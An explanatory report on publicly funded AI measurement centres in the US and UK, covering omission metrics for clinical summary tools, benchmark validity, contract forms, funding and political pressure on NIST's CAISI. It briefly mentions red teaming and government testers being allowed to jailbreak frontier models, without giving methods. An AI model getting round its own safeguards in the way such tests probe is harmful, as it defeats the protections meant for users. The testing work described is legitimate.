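# University and government centres for AI measurement: how they are organised and how their research reaches practice

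## What AI measurement is and who pays for it

AI measurement means finding out what an AI system does well, how often it fails and in what ways, using tests that other people can repeat. It draws on metrology, the science of measurement, whose practitioners define a quantity, measure it repeatably and state how far off the result may be. Governments have begun to pay for AI measurement centres, whose main task is to develop such tests. Some are in universities, like AIMSEC, which Carnegie Mellon University runs with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others are in national laboratories, like the Centre for AI Measurement at the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

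Perrier (2025) explains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* why AI is harder to measure than length or temperature. The properties people care about, such as fairness or robustness, have no agreed scale. Testers have to infer them from indirect signs, results vary with the setting, and the system itself may change between tests. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026.

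### A hospital chooses a summary tool

Hospitals have started using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read a patient's notes and write a summary for the doctor. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three of these tools, one from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, and others at Stanford and Penn Medicine. Suppose a hospital is offered two such tools and must decide which, if either, to give its doctors.

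Measuring an AI tool starts with choosing which property to measure. "Accuracy" covers at least two properties, because a summary can contain something the record does not support (a hallucination) or lack something important (an omission). In 2024, before roll-out, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's AI chart review tool on recent records. Their written comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*). The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so these counts are a poor guide to current products. Omissions were also the most common problem in a ten-week hospital trial reported by TechTarget. Of 100 summaries that physicians reviewed, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations.

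So the hospital settles on omissions, and now needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. Lin and colleagues define an omission through two judgments on each sentence of the record: is it salient, meaning that a clinician would probably include its content in a summary, and does the AI summary cover it? Their program learned salience from 5,000 past admissions for which clinicians had written the summaries. It ranks every sentence in a new record and keeps the top *K* (they used 100). A language model then grades each of these 0, 1 or 2, for content that is absent from the AI summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. The sentences with a 0 are the candidate omissions:

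$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \operatorname{TopK}(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \}$$

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the record, *B̂* the AI summary, *f*<sub>sal</sub> the salience score and *f*<sub>cov</sub> the coverage grade. The definition assumes that what clinicians used to write down is what matters. If they habitually left out something important, the program would tend to miss it too.

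Lin and colleagues drew their cases from internal medicine stays of more than 24 hours, which would be the wrong sample for a hospital that wants the tool in its emergency department. At San Diego, the tool used one fixed prompt for every department, though emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a record. Kahl and colleagues think the single prompt probably caused some of the omissions.

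The choice of scoring method can affect the result considerably. In a blinded review of the same 25 AI summaries, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary among the candidates from the OmitEHR program, but 3.3 among those from a second program, which used an LLM to judge importance. Neither figure is a full count, because the clinicians saw at most ten candidates per summary from each program. Human graders also differ. When two clinicians graded 300 sentences by the same rubric, their agreement was 0.647 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

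Measurement also involves estimating uncertainty. If the 100 summaries in the ten-week trial were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval around 25 omissions in 100 runs from roughly 17% to 35%. A hospital that had set its limit at 20% could not tell from those results whether the tool had passed.

A hospital deciding whether to use an LLM for discharge summaries also needs to compare its summaries with doctors' own, which have gaps too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital, each with one by a physician and one by an LLM. Eight clinicians scored them without knowing which was which. The LLM's summaries were less complete (4.5 out of 5 against 5) and about equally correct. Both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the LLM's in 85.3%.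 The hospital has to judge whether the time saved is worth that difference.

### The vocabulary of testing

NIST's collective name for these checks is TEVV: test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, treats evaluation as the broad term, for any documented way of judging whether a system meets a set of criteria. The other three fall under it:

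- Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining a measurable characteristic. Counting omissions by a fixed rule is testing.
- Verification is a check against the specification. If the hospital's contract calls for a summary within 30 seconds that lists every current drug, the vendor can verify both points without ever meeting a doctor.
- Validation is a check against the intended use, so it requires knowledge of the users and their setting. A tool can pass verification and fail validation, because the hospital may have specified the wrong thing.

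Testers also choose how close to real use they want to get. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, describe a NIST research programme with three levels. Model testing checks whether the system has the capabilities its makers claim. Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures. For the summary tool, a red team might feed in two notes that contradict each other, or a record too long for the model to read. (The San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned such limits.)

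Field testing gives the system to real or realistic users in the setting where they would use it. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a trial registration, describes a field test in which a health system randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's summary tool or work as usual, and observes them for 90 days before rolling the tool out to everyone. According to its title, the trial aims to reduce doctors' mental workload. A hospital worried about omissions in the summaries would also have to count them.

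### Why a published score may not help

Field trials are slow and expensive, so buyers tend to look first for a published benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. How useful its scores are depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

Medicine offers an unusually direct test of whether benchmark scores predict performance on real cases. MedQA is a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues matched each question to ten real patient cases that centred on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored lower on the exam (54%)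 but higher on the real cases (48%), so a buyer who relied on exam scores would have chosen the model that did worse on real cases. For GPT-4, a correct exam answer barely raised the chance of success on the matching cases, from 28% to 29%.

The comparison is rough because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes and a shared drug or diagnosis is a loose way to match cases. Both models are also old. Newer models' higher exam scores do not make the test more valid, and someone would have to repeat the matching to find out whether scores now predict performance on real notes. MedQA also has no task in which a model summarises a record, so even a valid score would not measure the property the hospital chose.

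The weakness extends beyond medicine. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their items from whatever data was convenient. Schwartz and colleagues add that a model scores too high if the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. They also note that benchmark datasets are usually static and test the model in isolation, without users. Because hospitals differ in their patients and in how their staff write notes, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a way to generate fresh tests for each institution.

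### The case for public money, and the reply

A good omission test is expensive because it takes thousands of patient records and many hours of clinicians' time. If one vendor pays for a test and publishes the method, its rivals can use it free to improve and advertise their own products. The vendor bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend less on such tests than they are worth to vendors, hospitals and patients together. It could keep the test secret, but then no hospital could use it to compare two products. Economists would call a published test a public good, because many can use it at once and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made a similar case for state funding of basic research around 1960.

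Hospitals also pay for duplicated work if each has to build its own test from scratch. For decades, NIST has run evaluations that are open to anyone and use common tasks, data and metrics. Schwartz and colleagues credit this approach with lower overhead and reproducible results.

Firms and non-profits already build methods for measuring AI and sometimes give them away, so it is hard to argue that nobody will build tests unless the state pays. For example, *KnowBench* (2026) is a benchmark based on the practice of customers of Knowtex, a clinical documentation firm. It scores an AI system by how much work the system removes, measured by comparing its draft with the text the clinician finally signs. The paper calls the benchmark "the property of no one". Government testers also use outside work. NIST (2026) lists agreements that provide access to private benchmarks, with partners that include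 the non-profits METR, RAND and SecureBio and the data company Scale AI.

But a firm that gives away a benchmark also chooses what that benchmark measures. *KnowBench* reports 97.99% for the system it describes, over more than a million signed patient encounters, and a hospital has no obvious way to tell how much of that figure reflects the product and how much the choice of measure. Benchmarks are plentiful, but only 53.4% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues gave any evidence of construct validity. Conference papers come from universities as well as companies, so this cannot show what firms would do unaided. The argument for public money is therefore stronger for checking tests and running neutral comparisons than for creating more benchmarks.

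Four kinds of public body do most of this work in the US and the UK:

- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and writes guidance that organisations may follow or ignore. It runs shared evaluations but does not set pass marks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST unit that tests frontier models, the most capable ones. Its subjects include skills that could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and the security of AI agents.
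- The UK AI Security Institute, inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for the British government.
- National metrology institutes keep a country's reference standards for units such as the kilogram and the second, so that a kilogram in one factory matches a kilogram in another. NPL is the UK's, and NIST has the same role in the US.

### Where measurement fits in an organisation

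Someone at the hospital has to turn test results into a decision. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), divides that work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The hospital governs by deciding who answers for the tool and how much risk to accept, such as the 20% limit on omissions. It maps by writing down who will use the summaries, for which patients, and what could happen if one is wrong. This may be enough to decide at first whether to go ahead. It measures by testing the tool before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those on its wards, and by recording which risks it cannot measure. It manages by acting on the results, which includes buying or declining the tool, planning for failures, and keeping a way to switch it off. Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and the framework does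 not prescribe a fixed order. AI measurement centres mainly supply methods for measuring and depend on others for the rest.

### From funding to outcome

That dependence makes it useful to separate four stages. Funding pays for a centre's staff and equipment. Output is what the centre produces, such as a test, a guideline or a piece of software. Uptake means that practitioners use it. Outcome means that the use improves decisions or reduces harm. Any of the first three stages can occur without leading to the next.

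The most common problem between funding and output is delay. NIST announced its project to draft AI standards in March 2025 and took comments on the TEVV outline until that September. In March 2026 it still listed the full text as a next step. Part of the delay is deliberate, since consultation takes time, but a hospital choosing an AI tool in spring 2026 had only an outline to work from.

A method can go unused for years after it is developed. Statisticians worked out how to calculate the margin of error on a test score long before LLMs existed, and the calculation takes minutes. But only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

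The last link can fail even when people use a measure. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions in which residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones. The senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted polished text and overlooked its mistakes. A hospital that judged drafts by how little they were edited, much as *KnowBench* proposes, would have rated the AI drafts higher.

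## How the centres are contracted and funded

Governments can obtain AI tests by paying a university to research a problem, hiring a laboratory for specified work, or exchanging data and access with a company without payment. The legal form of the arrangement determines what the government may ask for and affects how soon the work starts and who can publish the results.

### Six legal forms

The names below are American, but other governments use similar arrangements.

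| Form | What the government gives | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money | Research for a public purpose, with regular reports |
| Cooperative agreement | Money and staff time | The same, with its own staff taking a substantial part |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Staff, data or facilities, but no money | The partner's staff, data, facilities or money |
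| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Usually no money | Voluntary cooperation, such as early access to an AI model |
| Procurement contract | Payment | Specified goods or services |
| Contract with the operator of a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) | Payment for each task, over many years | Research and support, ordered as needs arise |

NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024), a notice for the programme that funded AIMSEC, rules out grants whose main purpose is to supply products or services for the federal government's own use. For example, NIST could use a grant to pay a university to develop a test, usable by anyone, for omissions in AI summaries of patient records, but not mainly to have one product checked for a government hospital.

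The same rule covers cooperative agreements, but in these the agency has "substantial involvement", which NIST generally takes to mean working with the recipient on the approved research. For instance, NIST statisticians might help the university decide how many summaries to grade.

Universities, companies, hospitals and foreign governments can apply under the notice at any time, and they do not have to contribute their own money. NIST expects to make awards about 90 business days after the reviews end. Recipients then report on their spending and research every six months.

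The university cannot start any part of the research that involves human subjects, which can include work with their data, until a NIST grants officer approves that part in writing. This condition could matter a great deal for testing AI in real settings, since it could cover a field test with doctors or an omission test built on identifiable patient records.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a hospital could lend records and clinicians while NIST contributed statisticians and computers. Federal law does not let NIST pay its partner, so the hospital would need its own reason to take part. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses CRADAs and data transfer agreements to get access to private benchmarks and company data on how AI is spreading, and to share benchmarks it has improved. NIST's AI Consortium uses a single CRADA much like a membership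 agreement, covering more than 290 organisations according to NIST's March 2026 update.

An MOU usually records what two bodies intend to do and involves no payment. CAISI has MOUs with frontier AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. According to NIST, these agreements provide access to models before and after release, and waive terms of service so that CAISI's testers may "jailbreak" a model (try to get round its safeguards). Since NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, a developer could presumably withdraw.

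A procurement contract makes the government a customer. NIST could, for example, order 2,000 graded summaries by June and refuse to pay for work that did not meet the specification. This kind of contract suits an agency that needs an answer about a product it plans to buy. But the agency has to specify what it wants, which is difficult when researchers have not yet agreed how to measure the relevant property.

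An FFRDC is a research centre that a private organisation operates for the government under a long contract. In 2014, NIST hired MITRE, a non-profit that already ran six such centres, to operate one in support of its cybersecurity work. The contract has a ceiling of $5 billion over 25 years, which consist of an initial five years and four five-year options. The ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending, because NIST buys the work through separate task orders, the first three of which came to about $29 million. In return for this long relationship, the operator must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and of bias towards any company or product.

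### AIMSEC: a grant with "cooperative" in its name

Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had worked with NIST before AIMSEC existed. Its Block Center for Technology and Society had helped put NIST's AI RMF into practice and, according to CMU's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center*, had supported guidelines on red teaming for generative AI. Ramayya Krishnan, the Block Center's faculty director, became AIMSEC's research director.

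NIST announced the $6 million award on 24 September 2024. The centre has three goals:

1. Advance the science of evaluating and reducing the risks of AI systems.
2. Bring together universities, companies and public bodies to check whether the evaluation methods work.
3. Move the methods into practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* lists software toolkits and training among the means.

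The award organises the research into three streams: validity, reliability, safety, privacy and security; accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability; and the evaluation of generative AI. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, gives more detail on the planned work. CMU would classify the threats to large language models and build a set of attacks for testing new ones. It would develop robustness measures that better reflect how well a model withstands attacks in practice. It would also look for ways to provably stop models from memorising confidential data, even if that makes their answers less exact.

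These plans fit the rule against using grants to buy services. The record lists government, industry, academia and the public as beneficiaries, and the expected results include tools and procedures for people who build AI systems. NIST said the centre's work would also support NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which is compatible with the rule as long as serving the government is not the main purpose.

#### Is it a grant or a cooperative agreement?

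The federal record lists AIMSEC's award as a "project grant", and NIST also called it a grant, although the word "cooperative" in the centre's name suggests a cooperative agreement.

Another NIST award from the same period shows that the label reflects a real choice. It pays a standards body, the American Society for Testing and Materials, to set up a centre that supports US work on international standards. The amount is almost the same, at $5,999,564, but covers five years. HigherGov lists it as a cooperative agreement, and its description, unlike AIMSEC's, commits NIST staff to "actively participate" through technical assistance, collaboration and oversight.

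NIST staff can still work with AIMSEC. Carnegie Mellon University describes the centre as a place for NIST's researchers, the university's researchers and outside partners to work together. NIST's funding notice also lets any applicant propose a collaboration with named NIST employees, if those employees' managers approve. The word "cooperative" therefore describes how the partners intend to work, and does not show that NIST has a formal role in running the research.

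Besides the grant, which brings money into the university, CMU has a second legal connection to NIST. In March 2026, NIST listed Carnegie Mellon among CAISI's partners under CRADAs and data transfer agreements, which let the two sides exchange benchmarks and data.

#### What $6 million pays for

The award averages $3 million a year, which is large for the programme it came from. In 2024, NIST expected its Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of its AI research, to fund projects at up to $500,000 a year. The office of the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs, whose grants also cover AI, expected to fund projects at up to $5 million a year, so the award may have come from that office.

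The sum is still modest for a university centre with three broad streams of research. In its announcement, CMU named eight faculty members as guiding the centre and said there were many others. An equal split among the eight would give each $375,000 a year, which would also have to cover students, computing and overheads.

Carnegie Mellon University planned no subawards, which would have passed parts of the research and its funding to other organisations. This keeps the funding in one budget and reduces administration, but it could make the second and third goals harder to meet because both depend on outsiders. The university named human services, education, finance, transportation and energy as areas in which partners would try out the methods. A school district or bank that joined a trial would probably have to pay for most of its own staff time. The standards body's award, by contrast,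 includes money for two partner organisations.

#### What happens after two years

According to the record, AIMSEC's term runs from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026. When NIST approves a multi-year project, it normally provides only the first year's money. AIMSEC seems to have been an exception, because the record shows that NIST had committed the full $6 million by 4 October 2024. The university could therefore hire for two years without waiting for a decision on the second year's funding.

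That advantage ended with the award's term. NIST alone decides whether to extend an award or add money, and it considers the recipient's performance, the continued relevance of the work and the funds available. HigherGov's copy of the record dates from the week the award began, so it would not show a later extension. Continued activity would not prove an extension either, because theses and papers can appear long after a grant ends. If NIST did not extend the award, CMU's final reports are due by 29 January 2027, 120 days after the end date.

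Carnegie Mellon University's *AIMSEC / NIST Acknowledgements* gives researchers model wording for crediting NIST, including the award number, 60NANB24D231. Readers can find some of the research the award funded by searching published papers for that number, though they will miss papers that omit it.

### NPL: a contract without competition

For the Centre for AI Measurement, the UK government instead hired NPL under a procurement contract (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The contract runs for four years, from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030, and is worth £10.5 million before value added tax (VAT), or £12.6 million including it.

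The department ordered four things:

- a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of testing and evaluation tools for AI;
- research on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems;
- help for companies that are developing and checking products and services for AI assurance, the work of giving others grounds to rely on an AI system;
- coordination among assurance firms, measurement researchers and international partners.

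These are much less specific than an order for 2,000 graded summaries. They read more like the goals of a grant and let NPL decide which tests to build first. The contract does have performance indicators, including a minimum number of research outputs each year.

The department chose NPL without inviting other bids. UK procurement law permits this when, for technical reasons, there is no competition and no reasonable alternative supplier. The public notice states that these conditions were met but does not explain why.

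As the national metrology institute, NPL has a good claim to the measurement work. It is also a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative on international AI standards. Its claim to the other tasks is weaker. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists speakers from several organisations that already test AI or help others to do so. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is building a "proving ground" where developers and regulators can test systems against measurable outcomes. Advai, a London company, specialises in testing how well AI systems withstand attacks. Organisations like these might have bid for parts of the programme if the department had split it. A single contract is simpler to manage and keeps the research close to the companies meant to use it. But without rival bids, the public has little evidence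 of whether £10.5 million was a good price.

The department signed the contract on 21 January 2026, and NPL announced the centre eight days later. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, a government scheme to support new assurance tools. The official launch was set for 10 November, more than seven months after the contract began. Work had probably started well before the launch, since the launch programme included a talk on measurement protocols "in action". The event was also due to include details of future funding for organisations that want to get involved, so some money may eventually reach companies and other researchers.

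### MITRE: new centres on an old relationship

In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centres that MITRE would operate. One is meant to raise productivity in US manufacturing, and the other to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks. Both will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and encourage companies to use them.

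AI measurement is only part of the two centres' work. Their remit includes "technology evaluations", but NIST put more emphasis on building tools and getting companies to adopt them. It did not say how much of the $20 million would go to testing, so the whole sum should not count as spending on measurement. Combining these roles could also be a problem, because the same organisation may develop an AI tool and help to decide how well it works.

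NIST called the arrangement an "award" and an "agreement" but did not state its legal form or duration. It may be new work under the 2014 FFRDC contract, which MITRE (2024) said NIST had renewed until 2029. MITRE (2025) said the new centres build on its work operating that FFRDC, but this does not show which contract pays for them.

An established operator can take on new work quickly. In August 2026, NIST signed an MOU with the Department of Energy's Office of Science to support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* that NIST plans to run two of its efforts for the mission, including the manufacturing centre itself, through the MITRE centres. The manufacturing centre thus joined a larger national programme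 within eight months of being announced. This may bring it more attention and partners, but it also ties its work to the programme's aims.

### Binghamton: a gift and a state investment

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at the State University of New York (SUNY) at Binghamton, began with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. SUNY added $25 million in capital, according to its *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The founding budget includes no federal contract or grant. Capital normally pays for buildings and equipment, so the gift may have to cover most of the salaries.

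As part of the public capital commitment, Binghamton agreed to change its branding to fit SUNY's name and logo more closely, a requirement unrelated to AI. The announcement does not mention any conditions set by the donors.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the gift in January 2026 and launched the centre on 10 November. In January, SUNY described a centre at one university, with a national search for its leaders. By the launch, this had become a statewide effort with more than 80 researchers, who will test frontier AI systems independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University lead it as interim co-directors.

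The researchers can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project that New York's government, universities and donors share. This access doesn't appear in the centre's own budget, but it may be worth more to the centre than another few million dollars, because running large numbers of tests on advanced models takes a lot of computing.

### Comparing the money

| Centre | Who pays, and how | Total | Term | Average per year |
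|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMSEC, Carnegie Mellon | NIST, by project grant | $6 million | October 2024 to October 2026, as first registered | $3 million |
| Centre for AI Measurement, NPL | UK government, by procurement contract without competition | £10.5 million before VAT | April 2026 to March 2030 | About £2.6 million |
| Two AI centres, MITRE | NIST, by an agreement whose form it did not announce | $20 million | Not announced | Unknown |
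| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, SUNY Binghamton | Private donors by gift, and SUNY by capital investment | $55 million | Not announced | Unknown |

AIMSEC and the NPL centre are closer in yearly funding than in total funding. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, NPL's yearly average would be about $3.4 million, only slightly more than AIMSEC's. They differ more in how far ahead they can plan. Four years is enough to develop a test, try it with companies and revise it, while a two-year centre may have to apply for its next funding before anyone has used its first results.

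The other two are hard to compare because their terms are unknown. If MITRE's $20 million lasts two years, each centre gets $5 million a year. If it lasts five, each gets $2 million a year, which is less than AIMSEC receives. Binghamton's $55 million is the largest total, but $25 million of it is capital, and the university could spend the gift within a few years or invest it and use only the income.

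None of these totals includes all the resources the centres use. NPL has laboratories and staff that the government already supports, and AIMSEC can draw on CMU's professors and students. In other programmes, NIST requires partners to contribute. For a planned institute on AI in manufacturing, NIST offered up to $70 million over five years, expecting other sources to provide at least as much. AIMSEC's award record, however, shows no money from outside the federal government.

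### What each form gains and loses

An MOU can be the quickest to arrange, because nobody has to find money or run a competition. A direct contract also saves time, though the public dates for NPL don't include negotiations before signing. Grants take longer because outside reviewers must first read the applications. An FFRDC takes a long time to set up, but the agency can then quickly order new tasks from the existing operator. A gift avoids government procedures, but Binghamton still took almost ten months to go from the announcement to a launch with interim leaders.

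A procurement contract gives the government the most formal control, but its control in practice depends on the wording, and NPL's four tasks leave plenty of room for choice. With a grant, the agency has most influence when it selects the project and when it decides whether to continue it. NIST gave up some of that influence over AIMSEC by committing both years' money at the start. A cooperative agreement lets agency staff shape the work as it proceeds, which could help when nobody yet knows what a good test looks like, but it also makes the research less independent of the agency. In a CRADA or an MOU, the agency depends on what the partner is willing to offer.

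University researchers with grants normally expect to publish, and NIST encourages this by asking for details of papers and links to public data as they appear. Under a contract, the right to publish depends on terms that public notices rarely include. The UK notice includes a count of research outputs but no terms on whether the department can delay or change them.

MOUs restrict publication more directly. NIST says its MOUs allow evaluation results to be shared confidentially. Developers have good reason to want confidentiality, because a public account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers. But a hospital choosing between two AI tools cannot use results that only the developer and the government have seen.

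The two model evaluations that NIST named in its March 2026 update both concern models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them. University researchers can also study downloadable models without permission and publish what they find. To study unreleased models, they need an agreement with the developer, which a NIST grant does not provide.

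## Who sets the research agenda, and how independent the centres are

An AI measurement centre relies on government for money, and officials can use that dependence to choose its topics or hold back its results. It also relies on AI companies for access to their models, and it needs funding and leadership that last long enough to finish developing a method. NIST's CAISI has had problems in all three areas since 2025.

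### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to develop tests and guidelines for trustworthy AI. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he withdrew Biden's executive order on AI safety. The institute survived, as Fortune (2025) noted, but its staff were at risk because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to Axios (2025), it was targeting employees still on probation, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was so new. In March, Axios (2025) reported that the institute had so far escaped the cuts, partly because of objections in Congress.

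The institute's purpose changed soon afterwards. Early that month, NIST sent the members of its AI Consortium, then named after the institute, a revised agreement that, according to Biometric Update, removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the members' objectives. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI.

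The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. NIST counts over 25 that name it directly. Many are ordinary work for a measurement body, such as developing the science of evaluating AI and writing guidelines so that agencies can test their own systems. Others are more political. The plan recommends research on whether leading Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

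NIST had not finished that revision by August 2026, more than a year later, when its website still displayed the 2023 text under a notice that a new version was in progress. It is hard to predict how much NIST will delete. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. The plan's instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so NIST could delete a few references to diversity and keep this characteristic, or it could read the instruction broadly and drop it.

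The choice could affect how a hospital checks an AI tool. If the tool leaves more out of its summaries for patients who speak little English, the average omission rate won't show the difference. The 2023 framework gives staff a reason to check groups of patients separately. They could still do so under a revised framework, but they might have to justify it themselves.

Research on a topic can continue after the word for it is removed from guidance. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six planned task groups, one of which has "bias effects" in its name and will look for ways to reduce misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models. NIST will run this group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to help intelligence analysts use these models, so the work will serve a narrower group of users than before.

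In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses both names. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that other agencies were slower to switch. The change is awkward for a measurement body, whose work depends on stable definitions. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the government's term also covers ordinary tools, such as one that summarises patient notes. Legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any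 other name*.

### Choosing topics and controlling results

An elected government is entitled to decide what public money pays for, and some of its choices are easy to defend. According to Hansen, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants NIST to concentrate on standards and a common framework for evaluating AI, and to leave measures for particular sectors to industry. CAISI's focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons also suits a government body, because private testers usually lack the classified knowledge these tests may need.

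Controlling what a centre publishes is harder to justify than controlling what it studies. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

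The ban seems to have been partial or short. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the press first reported the ban. But the assessments that Budd and NIST cite all concern Chinese models. Even if they are all accurate, readers cannot tell what CAISI found in the American models it tested, which most American hospitals are more likely to use.

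NIST has also limited what the outside members of its consortium may say publicly. MeriTalk reported that NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting a new scope. The amended agreement gives members a fixed text for describing their part in the consortium and forbids any further public statement about it. Members who plan to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

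NIST has a reason for some restriction, since a vendor could advertise its membership as a seal of approval. The fixed text includes a statement that NIST endorses no product. But a ban on misleading advertising would have been enough to address that risk, and the broader rule also seems to stop members from publicly criticising the consortium's agenda.

### AIMSEC's research and NPL's questions

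A university centre should have more freedom, because its professors can draw on other employers' money and may have tenure. CMU AIMSEC's 2024 award included fairness in one of its three research streams. The centre lists 22 news items and events from May 2025 to October 2026, and none mentions fairness or bias in its title or summary. The items include webinars on evaluating AI in health care and finance, and an open-source testing environment called MARS. In one project, Ramayya Krishnan and Rema Padman developed a method that lets small AI models reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks, which could help rural hospitals that cannot afford the large model.

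This is weak evidence that Washington's priorities changed AIMSEC's research. The centre may have published work on fairness without announcing it on its news page. Several recent news items concern AI agents, a topic that has also attracted researchers with no connection to NIST. CMU's progress reports to NIST would be better evidence of what happened to the fairness stream.

At NPL, the government's contract left more of the agenda open, and the centre asked outsiders to help fill it. In September 2026, about five months into its contract, the centre opened a call for evidence on AI testing and assurance in the UK. The answers will help it decide which testing problems to work on first, according to *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026). NPL wanted to hear from companies that build or check AI systems, organisations that buy or use them, researchers, regulators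 and standards bodies. It asked what they could not yet test, what prevented them from testing it and where public support would help. The call closed on 9 October.

NIST also consults outsiders. For example, it received about 400 responses to its questions on the security of AI agents, but by then it had already chosen the topic. NPL asked earlier, when the answers could still change what it would study.

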